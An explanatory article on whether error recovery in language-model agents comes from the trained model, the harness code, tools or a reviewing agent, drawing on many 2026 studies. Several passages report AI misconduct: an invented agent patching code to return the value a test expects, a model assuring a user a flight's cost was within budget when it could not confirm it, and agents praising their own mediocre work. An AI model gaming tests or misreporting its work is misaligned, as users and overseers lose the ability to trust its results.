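# Whether error recovery in AI agents belongs to the model, the harness or the pipeline

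## The parts of a language-model agent and what counts as error recovery

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a large language model works on a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and taking in the results until the work is done. Connections drop, commands fail and the model makes mistakes, so an agent that finishes a long task has often repaired something on the way. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared agent software across 300 tasks. Of 1,400 runs that earned full credit, 403 contained an error, and recovery followed about nine in ten of the tool errors labelled in its general sample. The repair may come from the language model, the ordinary program code around it, a tool, or another agent that checks the result.

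An invented run includes most of these. A developer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The test needs a package that isn't installed, and the download times out. A few lines of code wait briefly and resend the request. The package arrives, and the language model receives no record of the timeout (event 1). The model then writes a patch, but the tests fail. The model receives the failure message and writes a different patch, which passes the tests (event 2). Before the developer sees anything, a second agent reviews the work. It rejects the patch because the new code just returns the value the test expects, and the run restarts from a checkpoint, a copy of the files and conversation from before the first patch (event 3). The third patch passes both the tests and the review.

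To the developer, a single agent seems to have got past three obstacles. Looking at the agent's parts separately helps show what got past each one.

### The model and the code around it

The underlying model, or "the model", is the trained network. It takes a context, the text it is given, and produces the next piece of output. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes it as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. When people say that a model "runs a command", the model has produced structured text that names a tool and its arguments, and another program has to act on it.

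That other program is the harness. As *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes it, the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions the reply calls for, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done. Joshi treats the reply as "a request, not a decision", since the harness may refuse, delay or lose it.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and harnesses on medical tasks, puts the loop into symbols. A harness h consists of three procedures (C_h, U_h, T_h):

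- C_h builds the context c_t for step t out of the stored state, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The model m then produces a response from its distribution π_m(· | c_t), the probabilities it assigns to possible responses given that context.
- U_h executes the action, collects the observation that comes back and updates the state.
- T_h determines when to stop.

The agent is the pair (m, h).

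In event 1, the failure and the retry both happen inside the executing procedure U_h, without a new response from π_m. Event 2 needs a new response from the model, with the test output now in its context. A different model in the same harness would therefore leave event 1 unchanged, provided it asked for the same package, but event 2 might go quite differently.

### The environment, the user and the awkward place of tools

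A model and a harness still need something to act on and someone to act for. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that any reported result belongs to a configured system

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates the task. They put prompts, memory, tool descriptions, verifiers and retry logic in H. The environment supplies the state that the system can observe, the actions open to it, the way the state changes and the consequences. U supplies the objective and the authority to pursue it. People whom the results affect, but who delegated nothing, stand outside U.

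In the coding run, E includes the repository and the package server, U is the developer, and H includes the retry code. The reviewing agent is harder to place because Zhu and Cai list verifiers under H, but this one contains its own language model, possibly a second copy of the same network, with separate instructions and a separate loop. The formula does not specify whether the reviewer's verdict comes from inside or outside the agent that wrote the patch.

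Tools are also split between H and E. A tool is a program that the model can call through the harness, such as a shell, a browser or a test runner. The test runner's description, from which the model learns that it exists and what arguments it takes, is in H. Its execution, which runs real tests on real files, happens in E. In event 1, the Python package installer pip, which has its own retry setting, might have resent the request before the harness detected any trouble. The recovery would then have belonged to a tool, though neither the developer nor the model could have told the difference.

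Other writers divide the parts differently. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts filesystems, browsers and sandboxes (sealed-off machines in which an agent's commands run) as parts of the harness, which leaves much less for the environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted agent service, separates the sandbox from the harness and both from the session, a durable log of everything that has happened. If a sandbox container fails, the harness catches the failure and passes it to Anthropic's model, Claude, as a tool-call error. If Claude decides to retry, a new container can start. If the harness crashes, a new one picks up from the session log, and Claude has no part in the restart. A container failure is an infrastructure fault much like the timeout in event 1, and here the model decides whether to retry because engineers designed the system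 that way.

### Base models, scaffolds and two kinds of harness

The vocabulary is still unsettled, and two of its ambiguities can mislead a reader on exactly this subject.

Strictly, a base model is one that has been pretrained to predict a large body of text but has not yet been post-trained to act as an assistant or agent. Many writers on agents use the term loosely for whatever model sits inside the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) says a harness "turns a base model into an agent", and *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) divides an agent into the base model and everything around it. Both mean the underlying model, which in a working product has nearly always been post-trained. The difference matters for error recovery because some of the relevant habits may come from post-training. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes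 coding agents' tendency to keep trying on blocked tasks to training that rewards completion, which a strict base model has not had.

The terms "scaffold" and "harness" are used inconsistently. In the narrow sense given in Hugging Face's glossary, scaffolding is what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format), and the harness is the layer that runs the loop. The glossary also notes that "harness" is used for the whole thing in products such as Claude Code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is summarized as "Agent = Model + Harness", a slogan that *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces to a series of articles by Trivedy, published by the software company LangChain in early 2026. The broad sense is more useful here because the main question is whether a piece of recovery came from the trained network or from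 something else.

An evaluation harness is the software that hands out test tasks and grades the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) distinguishes it from an agent harness by timing, since an agent harness acts while the task is running and an evaluation harness measures afterwards. The paper also proposes four conditions that a system must meet to count as an agent harness. It needs a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of the context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Macedo counts retry logic as optional, so a system can meet all four conditions and still respond to a timeout only by passing the error text to the model. In such a system, event 1 would have turned into something like event 2.

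### What recovery is, and its four steps

Error recovery is a return to progress on the task after something has gone wrong. The definition must leave open what causes the return, because that is the question to be answered. It also excludes several things that resemble recovery.

Error recovery can mean finishing the task after an error, but an agent can do that without correcting the error. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected errors that agents had made unprompted, saved the state of the environment just after each one, and had 12 models continue from the saved states. In tests with simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that finished the task left the original error in place, including cases where a duplicate payment remained. Their scoring counts a recovery as complete only if the agent corrects the error, finishes the task and, on customer-service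 tasks, honestly tells the user about the error. On those tasks, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors when given repair guidance but completed no recoveries. This strict standard seems right for judging whether an agent is safe to leave alone with a bank account, while a looser standard that requires only a return to progress is enough for asking what got a run moving again.

Persistence is also different from recovery. Chen and colleagues planted faults in the environments of otherwise solvable repair tasks. Some faults, such as a Git command that fails once, clear on a retry, while others, such as a read-only source folder, need outside help. When outside help was needed, the agent collected enough evidence to establish this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% it still continued until it had used up its budget. In those runs, the agent should have stopped and asked for help, and the return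 to progress would then have depended on U.

Running a recovery mechanism is also not enough to count as error recovery. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) gathered 128 public reports of checkpoints, retries, undo commands and similar mechanisms at work in real runs, and only 19 of them describe a full recovery. Most of the reports come from issue trackers, where people write when something has broken, so these figures can't be used to estimate a success rate. They do show that an agent that rolled back has not necessarily recovered.

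Error recovery has four steps: detecting the error, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking the result.

| Step | Event 1: download times out | Event 2: first patch fails | Event 3: reviewer rejects second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A timer in the harness | The test runner | The reviewing agent |
| Choosing | A retry rule that a programmer wrote in advance | The model | The reviewing agent rejects; a harness rule selects the checkpoint |
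| Carrying out | The harness resends the request | The model writes a patch; the harness and tools apply it | The harness restores the saved state; the model writes a third patch |
| Checking | The installer's success code | The test runner | The test runner and the reviewing agent |

Event 2 was only partly the model's own recovery. The model chose the new patch, but a test suite caught the mistake, and the same suite then passed a patch it should have rejected. Event 3 exists because tests can miss errors like this. A reviewer separate from the author is also useful when no tests are available. Anthropic's engineers, writing about harnesses for long-running work, report that agents asked to evaluate their own output tend to praise it even when it is plainly mediocre.

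Working systems divide the steps in much the same way. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), ordinary code uses the tool results from a run to recompute the total the run reported. If the check flags the run, the system rolls it back to a checkpoint and continues with new model calls. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), on agents that operate a desktop, uses one prompted role to detect the error and another to choose the step to rewind to. *Sentry* (2026) uses a separate verifier for the last step, with instructions to judge whether the exact failure that triggered the repair is gone, regardless of the state of the overall task. *HerAgent* (2026), a harness that sets up software environments, covers all four steps for cases close to event 1. It diagnoses a failed package installation from the error log, patches the step, replays it from the last good checkpoint and validates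 the result. If no patch works within a fixed budget, it looks for the fault in an earlier step and rolls back further.

Papers also use the term "recovery" differently. *Work Agents* (2026) reserves it for the repair alone and treats verification and replanning as separate functions. Zhu and Cai describe recovery as a function of the harness, but they also count it as an improvement in the model's competence when the model recovers from a wider class of errors under a fixed interface. Both usages are reasonable, but together they make a sentence such as "agents now recover better from errors" ambiguous, since it could mean that the network improved or that the retry rule did.

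An experimenter can also supply the steps one at a time. Dokme and colleagues gave their models one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the notice plus the location of that action, or both plus a repair plan. In one group of tasks, built from scripted series of user requests, the notice and the location changed almost nothing. The repair plan raised corrections from 10 to 70 of 228 runs on errors with a known fix, so the missing step in those tasks was mostly choosing a repair. In a separate control, the harness applied the correction itself. The experimenters reported those runs separately because a correction by the harness is not evidence that the model can make one.

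The same care about attribution matters outside benchmarks, because people often take persistence through obstacles as the sign of a goal. The coding run got past three obstacles. A retry rule handled the first, and few people would say that a retry rule has a goal. The trained model handled the second, but it was inside a loop that kept calling it, and a test suite showed it the failure. At the third, the model had already produced a patch that passed the tests, and the reviewer prompted it to continue.

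## Recovery performed by the model

In event 2 of the coding run, the model's first patch failed the tests and its second patch passed them. Four things happened in between:

1. The harness ran the tests and kept the output, which named the failing test and gave the value it expected and the value it got.
2. The context-building procedure C_h put that output into the next context, c_t, together with the task, the first patch and the files the model had already read.
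3. The model produced new text from π_m(· | c_t). The text began with some reasoning, which named a likely cause and dropped the first plan.
4. The text ended in a tool call containing the second patch. The harness applied the patch and ran the tests again.

Step 3 came from the model's weights. The model read the failure message, guessed at the cause and came up with something else to try. This depended on two things from outside the weights: a sign that something had gone wrong and a record of earlier steps. If the harness had reported only that the command had finished, nothing in c_t would have indicated that the first patch had failed. If C_h had cut the first patch from the context to save space, the model might well have written it again.

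A model can detect a mistake without an error message. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) includes a run in which a user wants a spending limit worth 20,000 Chinese yuan. The model called a currency converter and the budget tool in the same step, and it set the limit to 20,000 although the tool takes dollars. Both calls succeeded. When the converted figure, 2,857.14, appeared in the context alongside the limit of 20,000, the model recognized in its reasoning that the limit was wrong and reset it. Later, the user asked for a flight costing at most $2,500, and the booking tool returned a confirmation without a price. The model noted in its reasoning that it could not confirm the cost, but it did not act on the problem and assured the user that the cost was within the allowable range.

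### Correction without outside feedback

Researchers have disputed since 2023 how well models can find their own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined intrinsic self-correction as a model's attempt to correct its answer using only its own abilities. They asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review in context. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

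Earlier papers had reported gains from much the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that two of them had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model's answer was right. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The key was used both to detect errors and to check new answers, so the model only had to come up with a different answer. Because the loop stopped at a right answer, it could never replace one with a wrong answer.

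Huang and colleagues concluded that the models they tested could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (2023) similarly separates finding errors from correcting them. In Dokme and colleagues' scripted tasks, however, the error location alone hardly helped.

More recent work counts rescues, the wrong answers that a revision puts right, separately from harms, the right answers that it spoils. Let a be the share of answers that were right before the revision, r the share of wrong answers that the revision rescues and h the share of right answers that it harms. Accuracy then changes by

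Δ = (1 − a)r − ah.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applied this accounting to 29 open-weight models. On grade-school maths, Llama-3.1-8B rescued 35.0% of its wrong answers (r) and harmed 19.1% of its right ones (h). Its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points, but only because it began at 17.4%, with far more wrong answers than right ones. At these rates, revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of r/(r + h), or about 65%. A model that began at 90% and revised at the same rates would lose nearly 14 points. This also helps to explain the 2023 result for GPT-4, which began at 95.5% and so had few wrong answers to rescue and many right ones to harm.

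Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 pairings of model and task. The pairings include only open-weight models and differ in prompts and length limits, so the count is a poor guide to the strongest current models.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, got better results from newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Revision raised scores on every benchmark when results were pooled across the models. The gains were especially large on Boolean satisfiability, which means finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding these values is hard, but checking a proposed set takes only substitution. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors there and turned at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on sets of general reasoning and expert-knowledge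 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower after revision at Codenames, a word-association game with no clear right answer, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns.

Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with a single first answer, not with a vote among several fresh answers using the same amount of computation, which is the kind of test Huang and colleagues had asked for. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation. Even so, the "cannot" in the 2023 title no longer holds without qualification. Models can often correct themselves unaided when the context already contains something to check an answer against, but they are unreliable otherwise. Outside resources make correction more reliable, as *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports, and a coding agent has such a resource whenever it runs a test suite.

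### Training recovery into the weights

Many of an agent's mistakes occur in steps that no test checks. Li and Cai ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters, on two benchmarks of multi-step tool use. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked every step that was clearly wrong given what the agent knew at the time, excluding failures that began in a tool. About 84% of the runs contained an error. The agent later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, and corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that had any.

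Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, aims to raise those figures through reinforcement learning, which makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If an agent rarely recovers from errors, this training has few recoveries to reward, so ReflectPO creates some.

The agent makes eight attempts at each task while the training code saves the state of the environment along the way. The code then searches the attempts for forks, where attempts that had been identical until then took different actions and earned different rewards, and for loops, where one attempt repeats the same actions and gets the same results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, reads the relevant steps and writes a reflective hint. In one training example, the agent had looked up drugs under dosages such as "850mg tablet" and got empty results. The hint was to search by name and see how the catalogue stores dosages. The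 agent then tried "850mg" and the search worked.

The saved state from which the agent tries again is the recovery anchor. It lies after the mistake, so the consequences are still there to repair. The training code restores this state, adds the hint to the latest observation and lets the agent carry on to the end. If the original attempt earned a reward of R₀ and the new one earns R₁, every action after the anchor receives the advantage

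A = clip((R₁ − R₀)/σ, −1, 1),

where σ is a scale that the code computes over the whole training batch, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. A positive advantage makes the actions more probable and a negative one makes them less so. The original attempts earn credit too. At each fork, an action's credit, before scaling, is the mean reward of the attempts that took it minus the mean reward of all the attempts that reached the fork.

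Before the update, the training code deletes the hint that another model supplied. The update therefore raises the probability of the successful recovery actions in a context that contains the mistake but no hint, which trains the model to recover without one.

Hints given during training can help or hurt a model's later performance, depending on how much of the answer they reveal. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) compares several kinds of guidance for training a coding model, which is then tested without guidance. Guidance that explained when and why a repair strategy applies, without naming files or code, produced a model that averaged 38.3% over three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for training without guidance. Hints close to the actual answer raised success during training but produced a model that averaged only 32.7%. These hints had let the model skip much of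 the work of locating the fault and deciding on a change.

Li and Cai compared ReflectPO with other ways of improving the same model:

| Agent built on Qwen3-8B | Method | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No further training | 39.6 |
| CRITIC | Outside tools check the output and prompt corrections | 38.6 |
| Reinforce++ | Reinforcement learning on the final reward | 41.3 |
| GiGPO | Reinforcement learning with credit for single steps | 42.8 |
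| Fork credit only | Credit at forks, without hinted attempts | 43.2 |
| ReflectPO | Credit at forks, with hinted attempts | 45.4 |

Adding the hinted attempts to fork credit accounted for about 2 of the 5.7 points that ReflectPO gained over the untrained model. Recovery itself also improved modestly. Reinforce++ reduced errors but left recovery rates largely unchanged. With ReflectPO, the share of wrong steps that the agent corrected was 2.5 points higher than with Reinforce++, but roughly four in five still went uncorrected.

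This improvement is small, but it is evidence that the model contributes to recovery. Training changed the model's weights and left the tools, the prompts and the loop alone, so the higher recovery rate must have come from the new weights. A retry rule in the harness can't explain the gain, because the same rule was there before and after training. The model still relied on the harness to keep the record of the run and return the tool results. The gain might also be smaller in a different harness, which only comparisons across harnesses can settle.

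The measurement also has a weakness, because the judge scored each agent on its own errors. If training mostly removed the errors that were hardest to fix, the recovery rate would rise even if the agent had become no better at recovering. Dokme and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every model from the same saved mistakes.

### Errors that no message reports

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in a seven-hour survival game. All the models used the same harness (Claude Code), prompt and tools. The game rejected commands that broke its rules, such as building on unsuitable ground.

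Most of the agents eventually recovered from explicit errors. Every agent that ran out of food found more, and every builder that chose unsuitable ground later found a valid site. All but one of the agents that ran short of materials or lost a fight later crafted something or won. Eventual success is a lenient standard, though, and a short script that tried sites at random might have met it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, received 468 rejections for unsuitable sites while issuing seven successful commands.

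The agents did much worse when no message prompted them. A house in the game takes hundreds of actions to build, and a counter shows how many of its 37 parts are in place. The guide page on construction also describes a door lock, which requires two units of wood and one of stone. Five agents built all 37 parts. Three of them fitted the lock, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra turned to other activities as soon as the counter reached 37. The agents showed the same weakness when preparing for fights, and 12 of the 14 filled at most two of their five equipment slots.

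A missing lock is not quite an error, since an agent may have had better uses for its time. Lin and colleagues also ran the seven-hour season only once, so a rerun could change which agents remembered the lock. But other evidence also supports the general pattern, which suggests that much of the error detection in successful runs happens outside the model.

When the game rejected a building site, its rules detected the error and the harness delivered the message, so the model only had to choose a response. To install the lock without a prompt, a model had to compare the finished house with a page it had read hundreds of actions earlier. Adding a second counter, for locks, would probably have changed the result without changing any model's weights.

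Two earlier results fit this reading. Tool errors usually produce a message, and in *Harness-Bench* agents recovered from most of them. A wrong step may produce no message, and Li and Cai's untrained agent left most of its wrong steps uncorrected. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. But a high recovery rate in an environment with clear error messages is partly due to the environment, and the same model may recover much less often where errors produce no message.

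### Training inside a particular harness

Comparing m with m′ in a fixed harness treats the weights and the harness as separate, but some developers now train the weights inside the harness they will ship. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on models for coding agents, describes reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use, with the same tool interface and control code. The report adds that any change to that harness is "also a change the policy is trained against", where "policy" means the model under training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that the harness determines both the text the model receives and the actions it can take, so training through a different harness in practice produces a different policy.

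A model's performance can depend heavily on whether it trained in the harness it will use. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored more than 20 points higher when it trained inside its eventual harness than when the researchers added the harness afterwards. Xiaomi's developers warn in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that training in a single harness may tie a model's strategies to that harness, and they train in many small ones instead.

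Training of this kind can build a procedure written in code into the model itself. In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) started with a harness that makes the model check its answer. The model drafts a classification, the harness retrieves labelled cases that support the draft and others that contradict it, and the model then gives a final answer. They trained the model without the harness to match the predictions of a frozen copy that had the retrieved cases in its context. On a test of legal charges, the untrained model scored 55.3 alone and 60.2 with the harness. After training, it scored 69.5 alone, and adding the harness back lowered the score to 68.4.

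Ordinary reinforcement learning without the harness reached 62.4 on the legal test, so the model seems to have learned something extra from the harness. On a second test, on chemical reactions, ordinary training did almost as well (90.0 against 90.8), so the case for a transferred procedure is weak there. Zhao and colleagues also say that a network can learn a habit of planning or verifying, but training can't give it live access to a tool. In event 1, a model could learn to request the download again, but something else would still have to make the connection.

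Functions also move from the weights into code. During the second round of training in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, the coding model ran fewer tests on its patches, even though it had a testing tool and reminders from the harness to use it. A second model, which maintained the harness, rewrote the tool that prepares patches so that it runs the related tests automatically. It also added a hook, code that fires at set points in a run, to report any failures. In an agent like this, event 2 would look much the same from outside, but the model would no longer have to decide to run the tests. Removing the tools and hooks developed during training, with the trained weights held fixed, lowered the score by up to 7.7 points.

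When developers alternate between updating the model and updating the harness, even a careful record of the gains is hard to interpret. In *CoTrace* (2026), alternating updates raised the combined system's score on a set of test tasks from 78 to 90, with 5 points coming from harness updates and 7 from weight updates. But the model was learning inside a harness that had already improved, so some of the 7 points may depend on the harness updates.

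## Recovery performed by the harness and the tools

A harness can repair some errors, such as the timeout in event 1 of the coding run, without calling the model. Other repairs begin in the harness but need a new response from the model before the run gets anywhere. Five mechanisms are common:

| Mechanism | Trigger | What the harness does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with backoff | A timeout, rate limit or brief network fault | Waits, then resends the same request | Nothing, unless every attempt fails |
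| Output validation | A reply that breaks a format or rule | Repairs the format or rejects the reply | Writes a new reply after a rejection |
| Refresh | An observation that may be missing or out of date | Queries the environment again | Continues from the longer context |
| Loop detection | The same action several times in a few steps | Stops the run, warns the model or starts a rollback | Nothing, if the run stops; otherwise continues |
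| Checkpoint and rollback | A failed check, a loop or a request from the model | Restores saved files and context | Produces everything after the checkpoint |

Retries are usually limited to a short list of errors that a programmer considered temporary. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, built three coding harnesses, from a minimal one to one with many recovery controls, and published the settings. The two better-equipped harnesses make three attempts after a timeout, a rate limit or a network fault. They use exponential backoff, which multiplies the wait by a constant factor each time (for example, one second, then two, then four). If the error persists, the harness adds it to the model's context.

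Some errors should not be retried. In *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), the harness ended a run immediately when a provider's daily quota ran out, because waiting would only have wasted time. A retry can also do damage if the first request worked and only the reply was lost. Repeating a package download is harmless, but repeating a payment request could pay the same invoice twice.

When validation finds a usable tool call in a slightly wrong format, the harness can fix the format without the model, but if the reply contains no tool call, only the model can supply one. Khanal and colleagues' harness sends up to three corrective messages in that case and then stops. The two better-equipped harnesses that Zhang and colleagues built also reject empty patches, which would otherwise count as finished work.

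Loop detection alone does not recover a run. Khanal and colleagues stop a run when the same tool call with the same arguments occurs three times within six steps, which saves money on a run that is probably lost. In Zhang and colleagues' most complete harness, a similar detector triggers a rollback. The harness keeps the last ten checkpoints and goes back up to three.

### Tools that detect the error

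A tool can detect an error for the model, as the test runner did in event 2. The work left for the model then depends on what the tool reports.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MettleBench, a benchmark that makes this division easy to see. Each of its 82 engineering tasks has a hidden, ordered list of 5 to 12 criteria. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the criteria in order and returns a plain-language message about the first one that fails. The checking programs are ordinary Python, average 379 lines, and use no language model to judge the work.

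In one task, the agent has to repair a tool that searches a code repository for leaked passwords. If the first check fails, the agent receives a message that the tool still reports wrong statistics or fails its unit tests, with a suggestion to reconsider which stored objects the tool searches. The check has detected the error and narrowed down its location, but the model still has to find the faulty code and decide how to change it. If the message were only "submission rejected", the model would also have to narrow down the location itself.

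A test runner's output can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues found, in the logs of their coding runs, agents that treated a failed command, or a test command that had selected no tests, as useful evidence. An empty test run produces no failures, so a careless reader may mistake it for a pass. Without changing the tests, their most complete harness added a check after each step that often flagged such commands before the agent submitted its patch.

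### Rolling back files and context

Sometimes a good error message comes too late, because the agent has already destroyed something it needs. AgentRewind, the system that gives Zhuang and colleagues' paper its name, is a layer that attaches to an existing harness and lets the agent go back. It works as follows:

1. At each call to the model, the layer saves a checkpoint d_t = (c_t, s_t), where c_t is the model's context and s_t is the state of the files in the working directory.
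2. The model has two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
3. With the other tool, the model picks a checkpoint k and writes a note about what it has learned since then, such as an assumption that turned out to be false.
4. The layer ends the current run, restores the files to s_k and the context to c_k, and adds the notes from this and any earlier rewinds.
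5. The model continues from there. Everything before the checkpoint comes from a log, so no command runs a second time.

All four steps of recovery appear here, divided among three parts of the system. The checking program detects the failure and later checks the result. The model decides to go back and how far to go, and the layer carries out that decision.

One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical image files and then generate a catalogue, without changing six deliberately broken test files. It ran the catalogue generator in the wrong mode, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. When the agent continued from that point, it made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Restarting from the beginning restored the originals but discarded the repairs to the library, and the agent failed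 on all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it ran the generator, kept the repairs and finished the task.

The table gives the percentage of MettleBench tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

| After a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Restart from the beginning, with a record of past failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
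| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8 | 51.2 |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage over restarting was not statistically significant (p = 0.102 after correction for multiple tests). With GPT-5.4, the gain over continuing also appeared in two other harnesses, at 23.2 and 15.8 points.

Zhuang and colleagues also removed one component at a time. GPT-5.4 completed 51.2% of the tasks without the notes and 65.9% without restoring the context. When the harness restored the context but not the files, the model completed only 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for an agent with no rollback, probably because the restored context no longer matched the files.

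A further test isolated the effect of being able to rewind. The experimenters took 50 runs that had failed the same check five times in a row and made two copies of each, with identical files and context. They prompted both copies to try a different approach, but only one could rewind. The copies that could rewind recovered in 30% of cases, and the others in 8%.

Results on MettleBench probably overstate how much rollback helps, since many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as rewriting a repository's history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate less, from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting lowered it to 70.8%.

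AgentRewind restores only files. It cannot undo a message to a customer or a payment to a supplier, and the model may send either one again after the rewind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis of checkpoint and rollback in five agent frameworks that demonstrated double payment, among other failures. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a related fault in which restoring an old state brings back a permission that should have lapsed. One remedy is to log irreversible effects separately and check the log before restoring anything. Another is compensation, a second action that offsets the first, as a refund offsets a payment. Hapuarachchi reviewed 50 harnesses, runtimes and research systems and found that no harness had yet demonstrated the compensation guarantees that researchers evaluate.

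### One run, continued with and without a refresh

The 50 runs in the AgentRewind test had already failed, so rewinding could rescue them but could hardly make things worse. A harness that intervenes in the middle of a run has no such assurance, because the run may have been about to succeed. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, designed an experiment that counts rescues and harms together:

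1. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with about 14 billion parameters, carries out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text commands. The model always picks the most probable next token, so an exact replay should give the same run.
2. A quarter of the way through, the harness replaces the current observation with the one from two actions earlier. The simulated home itself doesn't change.
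3. Immediately, or after one, two or four further actions, the experimenters split the run into two branches with the same state, history and settings.
4. One branch simply continues. In the other, the harness performs a refresh: it executes an extra "look" action and adds the returned observation to the context.
5. Both branches run to the end.

Let Y₀ be 1 if the task succeeds without the refresh and 0 if it fails, and let Y₁ be the same for the branch with the refresh. The effect on that task is

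τ = Y₁ − Y₀,

which is +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 if the outcome is the same. Averaged over n tasks, the effect is (rescues − harms)/n. The experimenters also ran the comparison with correct observations, to see what a needless refresh does. Results for the main group of 106 tasks were:

| Observation before the split | Rescues | Harms | Net effect in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
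| Two actions out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.60 | −2.83 to 16.04 |
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.77 | −9.43 to 0.94 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither average is firmly established. The difference between them is 10.38 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 20.75. A separate group of 100 tasks showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with +4.00 points after stale observations and 0.00 after correct ones. After a stale observation, the refresh changed the outcome of 27 tasks, fixing 17 and spoiling ten. Reporting only the success rate would have shown the net gain of seven but hidden the ten spoiled runs.

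The obvious explanation for a rescue is that new information replaced old. A control experiment puts this in doubt. On a separate set of 67 tasks, Xiao and colleagues compared three interventions, each made four actions after the stale observation:

| Intervention | Net effect in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full refresh | +13.43 | 4.48 to 22.39 |
| Refresh with the returned content hidden | +10.45 | 1.49 to 20.90 |
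| Request to replan, without a query | +1.49 | −8.96 to 1.98 (as printed) |

The last interval looks like a misprint, since every other limit in the table corresponds to a whole number of the 67 tasks and 1.98 does not. The comparison between the two refreshes doesn't depend on that interval. Hiding the content reduced performance by only about 3 points, with an interval from −4.62 to 10.77 on the 65 tasks where both refreshes took place. Eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued were also rescued when the model couldn't read the result.

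The empty refresh may have helped because, like the other kind, it added an action to the run, which may have been enough to break up a faulty sequence. A model that always picks the most probable token can take quite a different path after a small change in its context. The model had also taken four more actions by then, so it may already have received the information it needed. A control with another harmless action would help separate these possibilities. The experiment shows that the intervention helped this model, but not that fresh information was the reason.

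On the same 67 tasks, interrupting the agent immediately after a correct observation lowered success by 8.96 points with the full refresh and by 14.93 points with the request to replan.

Since the branches are identical up to the split, any difference in outcome comes from the harness's decision to intervene. But the model chose almost every action after the split, in both branches. The 13.43 points therefore measure the effect of a refresh on Qwen3-14B in these states, and a different model might gain more or nothing. In the ten harmed runs, the harness delivered a current observation, but the model failed a task it would otherwise have finished.

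Many runs also needed no refresh. On 75 further tasks, without a refresh, the model succeeded on 81.33% after correct observations and 60.00% after observations two actions out of date. In most of the runs with outdated observations, the model either got past the error by itself or wasn't affected by it.

These results come from one fairly small model in one simulated household, with errors that the experimenters planted. The effect sizes shouldn't be applied to a coding agent built on a much stronger model, but the method could be used wherever an experimenter can copy the complete state of a run.

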